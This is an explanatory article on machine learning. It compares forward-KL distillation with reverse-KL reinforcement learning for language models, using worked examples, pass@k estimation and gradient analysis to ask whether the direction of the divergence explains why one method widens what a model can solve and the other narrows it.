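# Forward-KL distillation and reverse-KL reinforcement learning: does the choice of divergence explain why one widens and the other narrows what a language model can do?

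## What do forward and reverse KL divergence measure?

Given a prompt and the text so far, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampler draws one token and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Nearly all of those answers are gibberish with a probability close to zero. The model may give one stock reply nine times in ten, or it may spread the probability over thousands of different replies.

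In pretraining, developers fit this distribution to a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to produce text about a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Later training changes the distribution. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of answers that people or other models have supplied. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers or token probabilities of another, the teacher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers, a program checks each one against a known solution or a set of software tests, and training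 makes the correct ones more likely.

Several research groups have reported that distillation lets a model solve more problems, while RLVR concentrates it on problems it could already solve. A popular explanation is that distillation minimises one direction of the KL divergence and reinforcement learning minimises the other. To judge that explanation, we need to know what each direction measures, when the two disagree, and what counts as a problem a model "can" solve.

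### Two averages of the same log ratio

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of answers y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q can change the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

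Write p for the target, the distribution that training aims at, and q for the student. Then

forward KL = KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

reverse KL = KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

Forward KL is an average under the target and reverse KL is an average under the student, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines them the same way for a teacher and a student. The two therefore weight mistakes differently. If the target often gives an answer that the student almost never gives, that answer has a large weight and a large log ratio in the forward KL, which becomes infinite if the student's probability for it falls to zero. The same answer has almost no weight in the reverse KL. If the student often gives an answer that the target almost never gives, that answer dominates the reverse KL, which becomes infinite if the target's probability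 for it is exactly zero. It affects the forward KL only indirectly, by taking probability away from other answers. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, describes minimising reverse KL as avoiding false positives and minimising forward KL as avoiding false negatives.

The choice of weights also determines what we need to estimate each divergence from samples. Forward KL requires answers sampled from the target. Reverse KL requires answers sampled from the student and a way to compute each answer's probability under the target. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) uses this difference to explain why each method is usually paired with its direction. A text corpus provides samples but no probabilities, which suits forward KL, while a reward function can score any answer but provides no samples of good ones, which suits reverse KL.

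### A target with three answers

To see the disagreement in numbers, suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. The target gives A and C 49% of the time each, and B 2% of the time. A broad student gives all three equally often, and a narrow student almost always gives A.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
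| Broad student | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The broad student is much closer to the target than the narrow one when measured by forward KL, but the narrow student is slightly closer when measured by reverse KL.

We can see why from the individual terms. The narrow student almost never gives answer C, so C contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or 1.57 nats, to the forward divergence. The total is lower because A contributes a negative amount. In the reverse direction, C is weighted by 0.02 instead of 0.49 and contributes −0.06 nats. The broad student gives answer B a third of the time, although the target almost never does. This adds 0.94 nats to the reverse divergence and almost nothing to the forward one.

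The broad student's reverse KL grows as B becomes less likely under the target. If the target's probability for B drops from 0.02 to 0.001, with A and C sharing the rest, the broad student's reverse KL rises from 0.68 to 1.67, while its forward KL rises only from 0.32 to 0.40. A student can spread over several decent answers and still have a low divergence by either measure. Its reverse KL becomes large when it also gives substantial probability to the bad answers between them.

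It would be wrong to conclude that reverse KL is lowest for the narrowest student. Take a student that gives A every single time. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.49), about 0.71 nats, which is worse than both students in the table. The reason is visible when one splits the formula, as Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, do:

KL(q ‖ p) = −Σ q(y) · log p(y) − H(q)

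Here H(q) is the student's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is. The other term is smallest when the student gives only the target's most likely answer, but subtracting the entropy favours more varied answers. Reverse KL therefore penalises narrowing, but only by a finite amount. If a student keeps some set of answers in the target's proportions and drops everything else, its reverse KL is exactly log(1/m), where m is the share of the target's probability that it has kept. Dropping one of two equally likely answers gives a reverse KL of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and keeping only one of ten gives about 2.3. Dropping rare answers that together make up 1% of the target's probability gives only about 0.01 nats, whereas forward KL would be infinite even in this case.

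### One bell curve for two peaks

Most explanations of forward and reverse KL use a picture. The target is a curve with two separate peaks, the student must be a single Gaussian (a bell curve), and the picture shows where the best-fitting Gaussian goes.

Suppose the two peaks are equal, each with a standard deviation of one, and six units apart. The best Gaussian for forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred midway between the peaks with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both peaks, but it is highest where the target is about 45 times lower than at its peaks. The best Gaussian for reverse KL sits on one peak, with nearly the same width as that peak, and ignores the other. The wide curve has a forward KL of about 0.46 nats and a reverse KL of 0.94. The curve on one peak has a forward KL of 8.3 and a reverse KL of 0.69, which is again log 2 because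 the curve misses half the target.

The vocabulary comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics that uses the nearest member of a simple family in place of a distribution too complicated to compute with. Minka was already using "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak) in December 2005, along with "zero-forcing", since a zero in the target forces a zero in the approximation. For the opposite tendency, Minka took the word "inclusive" from earlier work by Frey and colleagues. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) uses "mass-covering", and adds that zero-forcing is usually called mode-seeking when the approximation has a single peak. Other papers call mass-covering behaviour "mode-covering" or "mean-seeking". The picture carried over to language models largely unchanged. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), for example,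 uses it to illustrate what happens when a student is too small to match its teacher.

Li and Turner's remark about single peaks matters because a language model's distribution can have any number of peaks.

### When the direction makes a difference

Both divergences are zero when the student equals the target and positive otherwise. So if the student can represent the target exactly and training converges to the best solution, forward and reverse KL lead to the same student. In the three-answer example, a student free to choose any three probabilities would end at (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) either way. The two directions lead to different students only if something prevents an exact match, and *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* gives two possible causes, "struggles in optimization or capacity". Zucchet and Linderman show that once the student is close to the target, the gradients of the two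 divergences, which determine each training step, agree to first order. A capable student that starts near its teacher will therefore follow practically the same path under both.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that the Gaussian picture assumes a student with one peak and continuous distributions. Neither assumption holds for a language model, they say, because it spreads its probability over a discrete vocabulary in any shape. In a toy experiment, they started two such students from the same point and trained one with each direction of KL. After 200 epochs (passes over the training data), both matched the target, whatever its shape. Early in training, however, the forward-KL student first fitted the tokens that the target makes likely, while the reverse-KL student first fitted the unlikely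 ones in the tail. Since real distillation runs may stop after 10 or 20 epochs, Wu and colleagues think this early difference is what matters in practice. They conclude that mass-covering and mode-seeking behaviour do not occur in the distillation of language models.

That conclusion is too strong. The toy student had a free parameter for every token of a single distribution, so it could always match the target, and the experiment only covers the case where everyone agrees that the direction doesn't matter. The effect can still appear when the distributions are discrete, as an example from Minka shows. Translated into tokens, the target answers "0 0" a quarter of the time and "1 1" three quarters of the time, but the student has to pick the two digits independently. Forward KL is lowest when each digit has the right frequency. The student then answers "1 1" nine times in sixteen, "0 0" once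 in sixteen, and six times in sixteen gives a mixed answer that the target never gives. Reverse KL is infinite unless the student never gives a mixed answer, which it can only achieve by always giving the same answer, and the best one is "1 1".

A language model conditions each token on the previous ones, so it doesn't have this limitation, but it must use the same weights for every context. Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model of that constraint. Their student is a single layer that turns a random 128-number code for each context into probabilities over 64 tokens, and they made its task harder by adding contexts. With few contexts, the student came close to its teacher and had nearly the same entropy under either direction of KL. With more contexts, it ended up with higher entropy than the teacher under forward KL and lower entropy under reverse KL.

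With too many contexts, though, or with a teacher whose own probabilities were very spread out, the reverse-KL student also ended with more entropy than the teacher. The split formula for reverse KL explains why: when the target is nearly flat, the term that draws the student to the likeliest answers hardly varies from one student to another, and the entropy term takes over. So the mode-seeking tendency is real but conditional, even in a model small enough to study completely. (Zucchet and Linderman did not see this reversal on average in their experiments with actual language models.)

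Post-training often meets the conditions under which forward and reverse KL lead to different results. The student may be much smaller than its teacher, its initial distribution may be far from the teacher's, and developers rarely train to convergence. Only experiments can show whether the difference is large enough to notice, and a clean experiment has to change the direction of the KL divergence while keeping the target distribution fixed.

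### Pass@k: counting what a model can solve

Neither divergence measures whether an answer is correct. To test whether training has widened or narrowed what a model can do, researchers mostly use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems.

For one problem, let p now stand for the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. That is the model's total probability on all correct answers together. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

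pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem with each sample, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, its pass@10 is about 10% and its pass@100 is 63%. With a thousand samples, success is almost certain. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems (Wang, Li et al., 2026, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*). Applying the formula to the average success rate would give the wrong result, because two models with the same average can have very different pass@k curves. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) compares a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10 the first model reaches 0.999, while the second stays at 0.5 however many samples are drawn.

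A high k is useful because pass@1 depends on both how many problems a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. As k grows, reliability matters less, and pass@k becomes roughly the share of problems the model has some real chance of solving. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k for this reason in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that average scores can underestimate a model that fails a hard problem in a few attempts but would solve it in more, and they sample up to 128 or 1,024 answers per problem.

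Estimating the number takes a little care. The obvious method is to measure the success rate on some samples and put it into the formula, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this comes out too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so an overestimate of p adds less than an equal underestimate takes away. With a true p of 0.01 and 100 samples, the plug-in estimate of pass@100 averages about 0.47, when the right value is 0.63. The remedy is to draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among the n would contain at least one correct answer:

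estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

"Can solve at all" should still not be taken literally. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, pass@k tends to 1 for every problem as k goes to infinity. Failure in a finite sample is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Wang and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 128 attempts shows only that p is below about 0.023, at 95% confidence. Guessing is a more practical concern. Dragoi and colleagues looked at a set of probability exercises whose test answers take only 30 different values, and the untrained base model got every one right at least once in 8,192 samples. Guessing at random among 30 values would get 97% of such problems right within 100 tries. Dragoi and colleagues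 prefer to count the problems a model solves with at least some stated success rate. Guessing matters much less for programming tasks, because a lucky guess seldom passes a whole set of tests. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues read part of the model output by hand. Among the hardest problems that the base model had answered in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. This supports their use of pass@k, but is less reassuring for benchmarks with few possible answers.

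A student's pass@k can easily differ from what its KL divergence would suggest. If only C is correct in the three-answer example, the broad student has a pass@1 of 33% and the narrow student 2%, but the narrow student reaches 87% at k = 100. If only A is correct, the narrow student is far ahead at k = 1, but the two scores are almost identical by k = 20. A student can therefore lose most of the target's variety without losing a single problem from its high-k score. The score falls only when the correct answers become so unlikely that even hundreds of samples miss them.

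## Which divergence does each training method minimise, and towards what target?

Papers on post-training often name the divergence without the target. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls SFT "a mode-covering forward-KL objective" and reinforcement learning "a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective" (mode-covering means the same as mass-covering). But a KL divergence compares two distributions, so we also need to know the target. It isn't obvious from the training code, which computes a cross-entropy loss for SFT and a reward, sometimes with a penalty, for reinforcement learning. To find the target, we have to rewrite each loss as a divergence.

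### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

SFT takes a supplied answer y and adjusts the student to lower −log q(y), the cross-entropy loss on that answer. Suppose the answers come from a distribution p. The average loss is then −Σ p(y) · log q(y), and adding and subtracting Σ p(y) · log p(y) gives

−Σ p(y) · log q(y) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ] − Σ p(y) · log p(y) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p)

The target p is whatever distribution produced the answers. Training the student can't change the target's entropy H(p), so any step that lowers the average cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. In the three-answer example, the target's entropy is 0.78 nats and the broad student's cross-entropy is 1.10 nats, so the forward KL is 0.32 nats, as in the table.

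If a teacher model wrote the answers, p is the teacher's distribution. Kim and Rush (2016) studied this case in machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Their ideal loss was the student's cross-entropy averaged over every sentence the teacher could produce, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. That sum has too many terms to compute, so they trained the student on one translation per source sentence, the best that a beam search (a search that keeps several promising partial translations) could find. This worked well, and the student was still minimising a forward KL, but the target was now a distribution that puts all its probability on one translation of each sentence. Between English and German, that translation had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

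Developers also change the target, less visibly, whenever they choose which answers to train on. Sampling from the teacher at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, makes the target a sharpened version of the teacher, and discarding wrong answers makes it the teacher conditioned on being correct. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes ordinary supervised training as minimising the divergence from the empirical distribution, which is the training set itself. If that set has one answer per prompt and training makes many passes over it, the loss is lowest for a student that has memorised that answer, because forward KL is mass-covering only over the answers the target contains.

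### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The reverse-KL half of the contrast, as language-model researchers usually cite it, also comes from Korbak and colleagues. They wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model, trained on human preferences, scores each answer. Developers had learned to subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the base model, but Korbak and colleagues thought few people understood the reason for it.

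Write b(y) for the base model's probability of an answer, r(y) for its reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · KL(q ‖ b)

We can put both terms into one sum by writing the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β · log exp(r(y)/β):

J(q) = −β · Σ q(y) · log [ q(y) / ( b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This already looks like a reverse KL, except that b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) doesn't add up to one over all answers. Let Z be its sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, the tilted target:

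p_β(y) = b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting it gives

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p_β)

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the student, so maximising reward minus the penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to the tilted target. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this equivalence is exact and holds for any family of students, restricted or not. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof, and notes that it was already known in research on control as inference and that variational inference rests on the same argument.

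This derivation contains two divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(q ‖ b), measures how far the student has moved from the base model. Training minimises KL(q ‖ p_β), which measures how far the student still is from the tilted target. At the start of training, the penalty is zero, but KL(q ‖ p_β) usually is not.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and p_β as the posterior. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, because minimising a divergence works well without it, and it degrades the model when the divergence is left out. Their distinction between choosing a target distribution and choosing a method for approaching it is useful here, because reverse KL is part of the method.

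### A reward of 0 or 1

In RLVR, a correct answer usually receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With these rewards, the tilted target multiplies the base probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the wrong ones unchanged, and then renormalises. If the base model is correct with probability a, the odds of a correct answer rise from a/(1 − a) to exp(1/β) · a/(1 − a).

Dymetman calculates that reaching a target that is correct 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. A single β therefore gives a different target success rate for each problem. Setting β to 0.23 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 80, which raises a 10% success rate to 90%, a 1% rate to roughly 45% and a 0.1% rate to about 7%.

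As β shrinks towards zero, exp(1/β) grows without limit and the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero. Each correct answer then has probability b(y)/a. This is the base model conditioned on being correct, which is the distribution we would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer. If one correct answer was four times as likely as another before training, it still is in this limit. Dymetman shows that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, this one is the closest to the base model in KL(q ‖ b), at a distance of −log a, or 2.3 nats for a base model that is right 10% of the time.

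A developer can't use this limit directly as a reverse-KL target. It gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, while a language model gives every answer some positive probability, so the reverse KL is infinite for every student. Training can only approach the limit through small positive values of β, and Dymetman argues that a student of limited flexibility can end up far from the limit as β shrinks. Forward KL to the same distribution is finite, and a developer can easily get samples for it by filtering.

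### When the penalty is missing or wrong

Much RLVR has no KL penalty. The technical report for the openly available language model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. The earlier derivation depends on this penalty. When β is zero, there is no tilted target, and the objective is just the student's probability of being correct.

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out what several popular algorithms maximise in this case. Let c be the student's probability of answering a given problem correctly.

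- REINFORCE, the simplest method, raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. It maximises c itself.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples answers from the student and runs SFT on the correct ones. It maximises something close to log c.
- GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the idealised case of a very large group, it maximises 2 · arcsin √c.

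All three functions increase with c, so each is highest for a student that is always correct, though they differ in how much effort goes to each problem. A student that repeats one correct solution scores the same as one that keeps the base model's whole range of correct solutions. Korbak and colleagues warned that plain reward maximisation ends with all the probability on the highest-scoring text, which is true when a single text has the highest score. With a 0/1 reward, many correct answers tie for the highest score, and the objective neither rewards nor penalises variety among them. The student's final distribution then depends on its starting point and the path that training takes.

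*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) interprets rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with 0/1 rewards, including GRPO, as also minimising a forward KL. The target is a frozen copy of the current student, conditioned on being correct. The forward KL from this target to the student has the same gradient as −log c, where c is the student's probability of answering correctly. A rejection-sampling step therefore moves the student, by forward KL, towards the correct answers it already produces. REINFORCE takes a step in the same direction multiplied by c, and by Davis and Recht's formula GRPO's multiplier is √(c/(1 − c)). These multipliers are 0.01 and 0.1 on a problem the student solves 1% of the time, and 0.9 and 3 on one it solves 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a hidden bias towards easier questions.

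The forward KL in this account is local, because the frozen copy has to be replaced after every step. It describes each update correctly but doesn't identify a fixed distribution at which training ends. Without a penalty, "reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL" is no longer a theorem about the algorithm, and each step can be described equally well in terms of forward KL.

Even when the penalty is present, the software may not apply the intended one. Nobody can compute KL(q ‖ b) exactly over all possible answers, so programs estimate it from answers that the student has sampled. Practitioners call the two usual estimates K1 and K3:

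K1 = log [ q(y) / b(y) ]

K3 = b(y) / q(y) − 1 + log [ q(y) / b(y) ]

K1 and K3 both estimate KL(q ‖ b) correctly on average. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that putting either one into the loss and differentiating gives the wrong gradient, because automatic differentiation ignores how changing the student changes which answers it samples. For K1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. For K3, which GRPO popularised, the average gradient is that of KL(b ‖ q), with the two distributions swapped.

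With a reward added, this swapped penalty leads to a different optimum, proportional to b(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a base model that is correct 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the intended penalty gives a target that is correct 99.96% of the time, while the swapped one gives 91%. Both targets multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward, so they keep its proportions among the correct answers, and the error is milder for 0/1 rewards than it might look. But this comparison treats each answer as a single choice. When a program applies K3 token by token to text the student wrote, Tang and Munos find that the resulting gradient is not that of any known divergence between whole answers.

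Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the variants by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Subtracting K1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, kept training stable. Putting K1 in the loss made training unstable, and putting K3 in the reward made it collapse. The common choice, K3 in the loss, was stable despite its wrong gradient, but K1 in the reward produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team has since corrected K3 with a factor that accounts for the difference between the current student and the version that sampled the text, which gives an unbiased gradient. Which divergence "GRPO" minimises therefore depends on whether the run had a penalty and on how the program computed it.

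### The target changes along with the direction

If the student converges and the penalty has the right gradient, SFT on a teacher's answers minimises forward KL to the teacher, while reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL to a reweighted copy of the student's own initial distribution. Switching methods therefore changes the target as well as the direction of the KL divergence.

Changing the target can matter a great deal. For example, a student model can solve a quadratic equation by factoring or by using the general formula. At the start of training, its answers are usually wrong, and the correct ones usually come from factoring, while its teacher prefers the formula.

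| | Factoring, correct | Formula, correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Teacher | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Teacher, correct answers only | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Tilted target, β = 0.23 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Tilted target as β goes to zero | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A student that matches the teacher uses the formula 80% of the time, and a student that matches the tilted target at β = 0.23 uses it 9% of the time. Both are correct 90% of the time. Both students match their targets exactly, so changing the direction of the KL divergence would alter neither result. Someone who saw only the trained students might still attribute the difference to the divergence and conclude that forward KL had taught a new method while reverse KL had reinforced an existing one.

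*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) gives correct derivations for both SFT and reinforcement learning, but it uses the same symbol, and the name "optimal policy", for the distribution that supplies the SFT answers and for the tilted target of reinforcement learning. This makes it easy to miss that the two distributions were different in the experiments. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and were filtered for correctness, while the reinforcement learning target was a tilted copy of a student with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

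The divergence and the target can be changed independently. Chen and colleagues also trained students by SFT on correct answers that the same student had produced before training. This minimises forward KL to the base model's distribution conditioned on correctness, the same distribution that reinforcement learning approaches as β goes to zero. Korbak and colleagues mention Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL to a tilted target and gets results comparable to reinforcement learning with a penalty. On-policy distillation, by contrast, usually minimises reverse KL to the teacher. Both divergences have therefore been used with both kinds of target, so it is possible to compare them while holding the target fixed.

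### From whole answers to tokens

So far each answer has been a single item with a single probability. Training a language model happens one token at a time, which introduces another choice that usually changes with the direction of the divergence.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio between teacher and student is a sum over tokens:

log [ p(y) / q(y) ] = Σ_t log [ p(y_t | y_<t) / q(y_t | y_<t) ]

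Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the prefix, all the text before it. For forward KL we average this over answers written by the teacher. The teacher has then written each prefix and also draws the next token, so the average at each position is itself a forward KL between two next-token distributions:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t average over teacher-written prefixes of KL( p(· | y_<t) ‖ q(· | y_<t) )

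For reverse KL we average over answers written by the student, and the same steps give

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_t average over student-written prefixes of KL( q(· | y_<t) ‖ p(· | y_<t) )

In the forward KL between whole answers, then, the teacher writes the prefixes and each token-level comparison is also a forward KL. In the reverse KL between whole answers, the student writes the prefixes and each comparison is a reverse KL. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, argue that nothing forces developers to keep these pairs. The prefix source determines in which situations the student gets feedback. If the student makes an arithmetic slip in its second line, it has to continue from a text that the teacher might never have written, and training on teacher prefixes gives it no practice in that. The direction determines how the two next-token distributions are compared once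 a prefix is given. Choosing the two separately gives four methods, which Zhao and colleagues match to established kinds of training:

| | Token-level forward KL | Token-level reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher writes the prefix** | Off-policy distillation (SFT if only the teacher's text is used) | Distillation in the style of offline reinforcement learning |
| **Student writes the prefix** | On-policy SFT in the style of DAgger | On-policy distillation in its usual form |

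Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed record of someone else's actions. In DAgger, an older imitation learning method, the learner acts and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached.

At a fixed prefix, forward KL has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the teacher's token probabilities as labels. Reverse KL has the same gradient as REINFORCE, where the reward for each sampled token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In this sense, on-policy distillation is a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher scores every token, instead of the finished answer getting a single score.

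The usual pairs persist partly because the two directions need different data. Forward KL can be estimated from the teacher's text alone, while reverse KL needs a token sampled by the student and the teacher's probability for it. The crossed pairs become straightforward when the program has the teacher's full next-token distribution and, in practice, when teacher and student share a vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues met these conditions and trained students with all four combinations, as did Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026).

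Piskorz and colleagues note that although the loss for the student-prefix, reverse-KL pair equals the reverse KL between whole answers, the usual update doesn't follow that quantity's full gradient. A change in the student affects both its next-token probabilities and the prefixes it will write later. To keep the computation manageable, the usual update treats the prefixes as fixed and so leaves out the second effect. The forward-KL update leaves nothing out, because the student doesn't influence what the teacher writes.

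Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also belongs to the student-prefix, reverse-KL pair, with the tilted target in place of the teacher. But the next-token probabilities of that target are not available. From the definition of p_β, in the limit of small β, the target's probability for a token is the base model's probability multiplied by

P(correct | prefix and token) / P(correct | prefix)

where both probabilities refer to the base model finishing the answer by itself. If the base model would succeed 10% of the time from the present prefix and 20% of the time after a certain next word, the target doubles the probability of that word. A teacher's probabilities take one pass through the network, whereas estimating this ratio means sampling many complete continuations for every candidate token. RLVR does without the ratio: it samples whole answers and gives each one a single reward at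 the end.

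## What can each method do with an answer the student almost never gives?

Suppose a teacher solves a problem with a method that the student would use once in a million attempts. If distillation can teach the student this method and RLVR can't, distillation will let it solve more problems. The usual explanation for this difference is that reverse KL puts very little weight on answers the student almost never gives. The gradients support this explanation for a single choice, but much less strongly for whole answers.

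### Three gradients

For every option y, a network computes a score z(y), called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: q(y) = exp z(y) / Σ exp z(y′), where the sum runs over all options. For now, treat each whole answer as one option with its own logit. Raising z(y) slightly raises log q(y) by 1 − q(y) times as much, and lowers the log-probability of every other answer by q(y) times as much. Putting this into each objective gives its gradient with respect to z(y):

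forward KL: q(y) − p(y)

reverse KL: q(y) · [ log( q(y) / p(y) ) − KL(q ‖ p) ]

expected reward: q(y) · [ r(y) − r̄ ]

Here r̄ is the mean reward of the student's answers. Training moves the logit down the gradient of a divergence and up the gradient of a reward. Reverse KL and expected reward are averages under the student, so their gradients contain the factor q(y) and vanish as q(y) goes to zero. The forward-KL gradient has no such factor. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change the reward gradient at the start of reinforcement learning, because the student is still identical to the base model and the penalty's gradient is zero.

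In this example, a model has only two possible answers. The target gives each half the time, but the student gives one of them, y, with a probability of one in a million. For the reward objective, y is correct and the other answer is wrong. The table shows the initial upward push on y's logit and the number of steps y needs to reach a probability of 25%, with exact gradients and a learning rate of one.

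| Objective | Initial push | Steps to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 14 |
| Reverse KL | 0.000014 | about 39,000 |
| Expected reward | 0.000001 | about 500,000 |

The reverse-KL push is about 36,000 times smaller than the forward-KL push. The logarithm in its gradient increases the push a little, since log(0.5/0.000001) is about 13, but not enough to offset a factor of a million. The expected-reward gradient has no logarithm, and its push shrinks further if the student already solves the problem in other ways, because r̄ is then higher.

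*D²-OPD* (2026), a distillation method whose target can favour tokens the student rarely produces, uses forward KL for this reason. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses the same argument to explain why reverse-KL distillation taught its students few new facts.

Theorists knew about these long waits before anyone applied reinforcement learning to reasoning models. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and exact gradients. If the best action starts at 5% and a worse one at 1%, training is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. If the two probabilities are swapped, the best action at first becomes even less likely, and training needs more than 7,000 iterations to recover. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that for any objective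 that is linear in the probabilities, such as expected reward, the worst-case wait grows in proportion to the number of actions, which for a language model is the astronomical number of possible answers.

How long the student takes to learn a rare answer depends on the update rule as well as on the answer's rarity. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each term of the reward gradient by the action's advantage (its reward relative to the average) times its surprisal, which is large for rare actions. For a single choice among several actions, they prove that with this weighting, the time to escape a policy concentrated on a suboptimal action grows only with the logarithm of the initial ratio between the actions' probabilities.

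### Most training runs never see the answer

RLVR usually can't compute its exact gradient, so it estimates the gradient from sampled answers. A run that samples 64 answers to one prompt at each of 1,000 steps draws 64,000 answers. The chance that a one-in-a-million answer appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^64,000, or about 6%. If it is the only correct answer, then in the other 94% of runs every reward for that prompt is zero, and GRPO gets no signal from it.

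If the answer appears, the update is large. The only correct answer in a group of 64 gets a normalised reward of √63, almost 8. The tiny average gradient in the table therefore comes from very rare but large updates. For single tokens, on-policy distillation can avoid relying on these rare samples by using the teacher's full next-token distribution, but the reverse-KL gradient is still only 0.000014.

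Distillation on the teacher's text avoids this difficulty because the teacher writes the answer half the time, but this advantage depends on the target. If we instead used forward KL with the tilted target at β = 0.23, which raises the odds of a correct answer about 80-fold, the answer's target probability and the forward-KL push would both be about 0.00008. In the limit of small β, the answer has all of the target's probability and the push is close to one, but we would have to sample the base model about a million times and filter the results to get a single training example. Forward KL works well on a rare answer once we have examples of it, which the teacher provides in distillation.

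### Where reverse KL is faster

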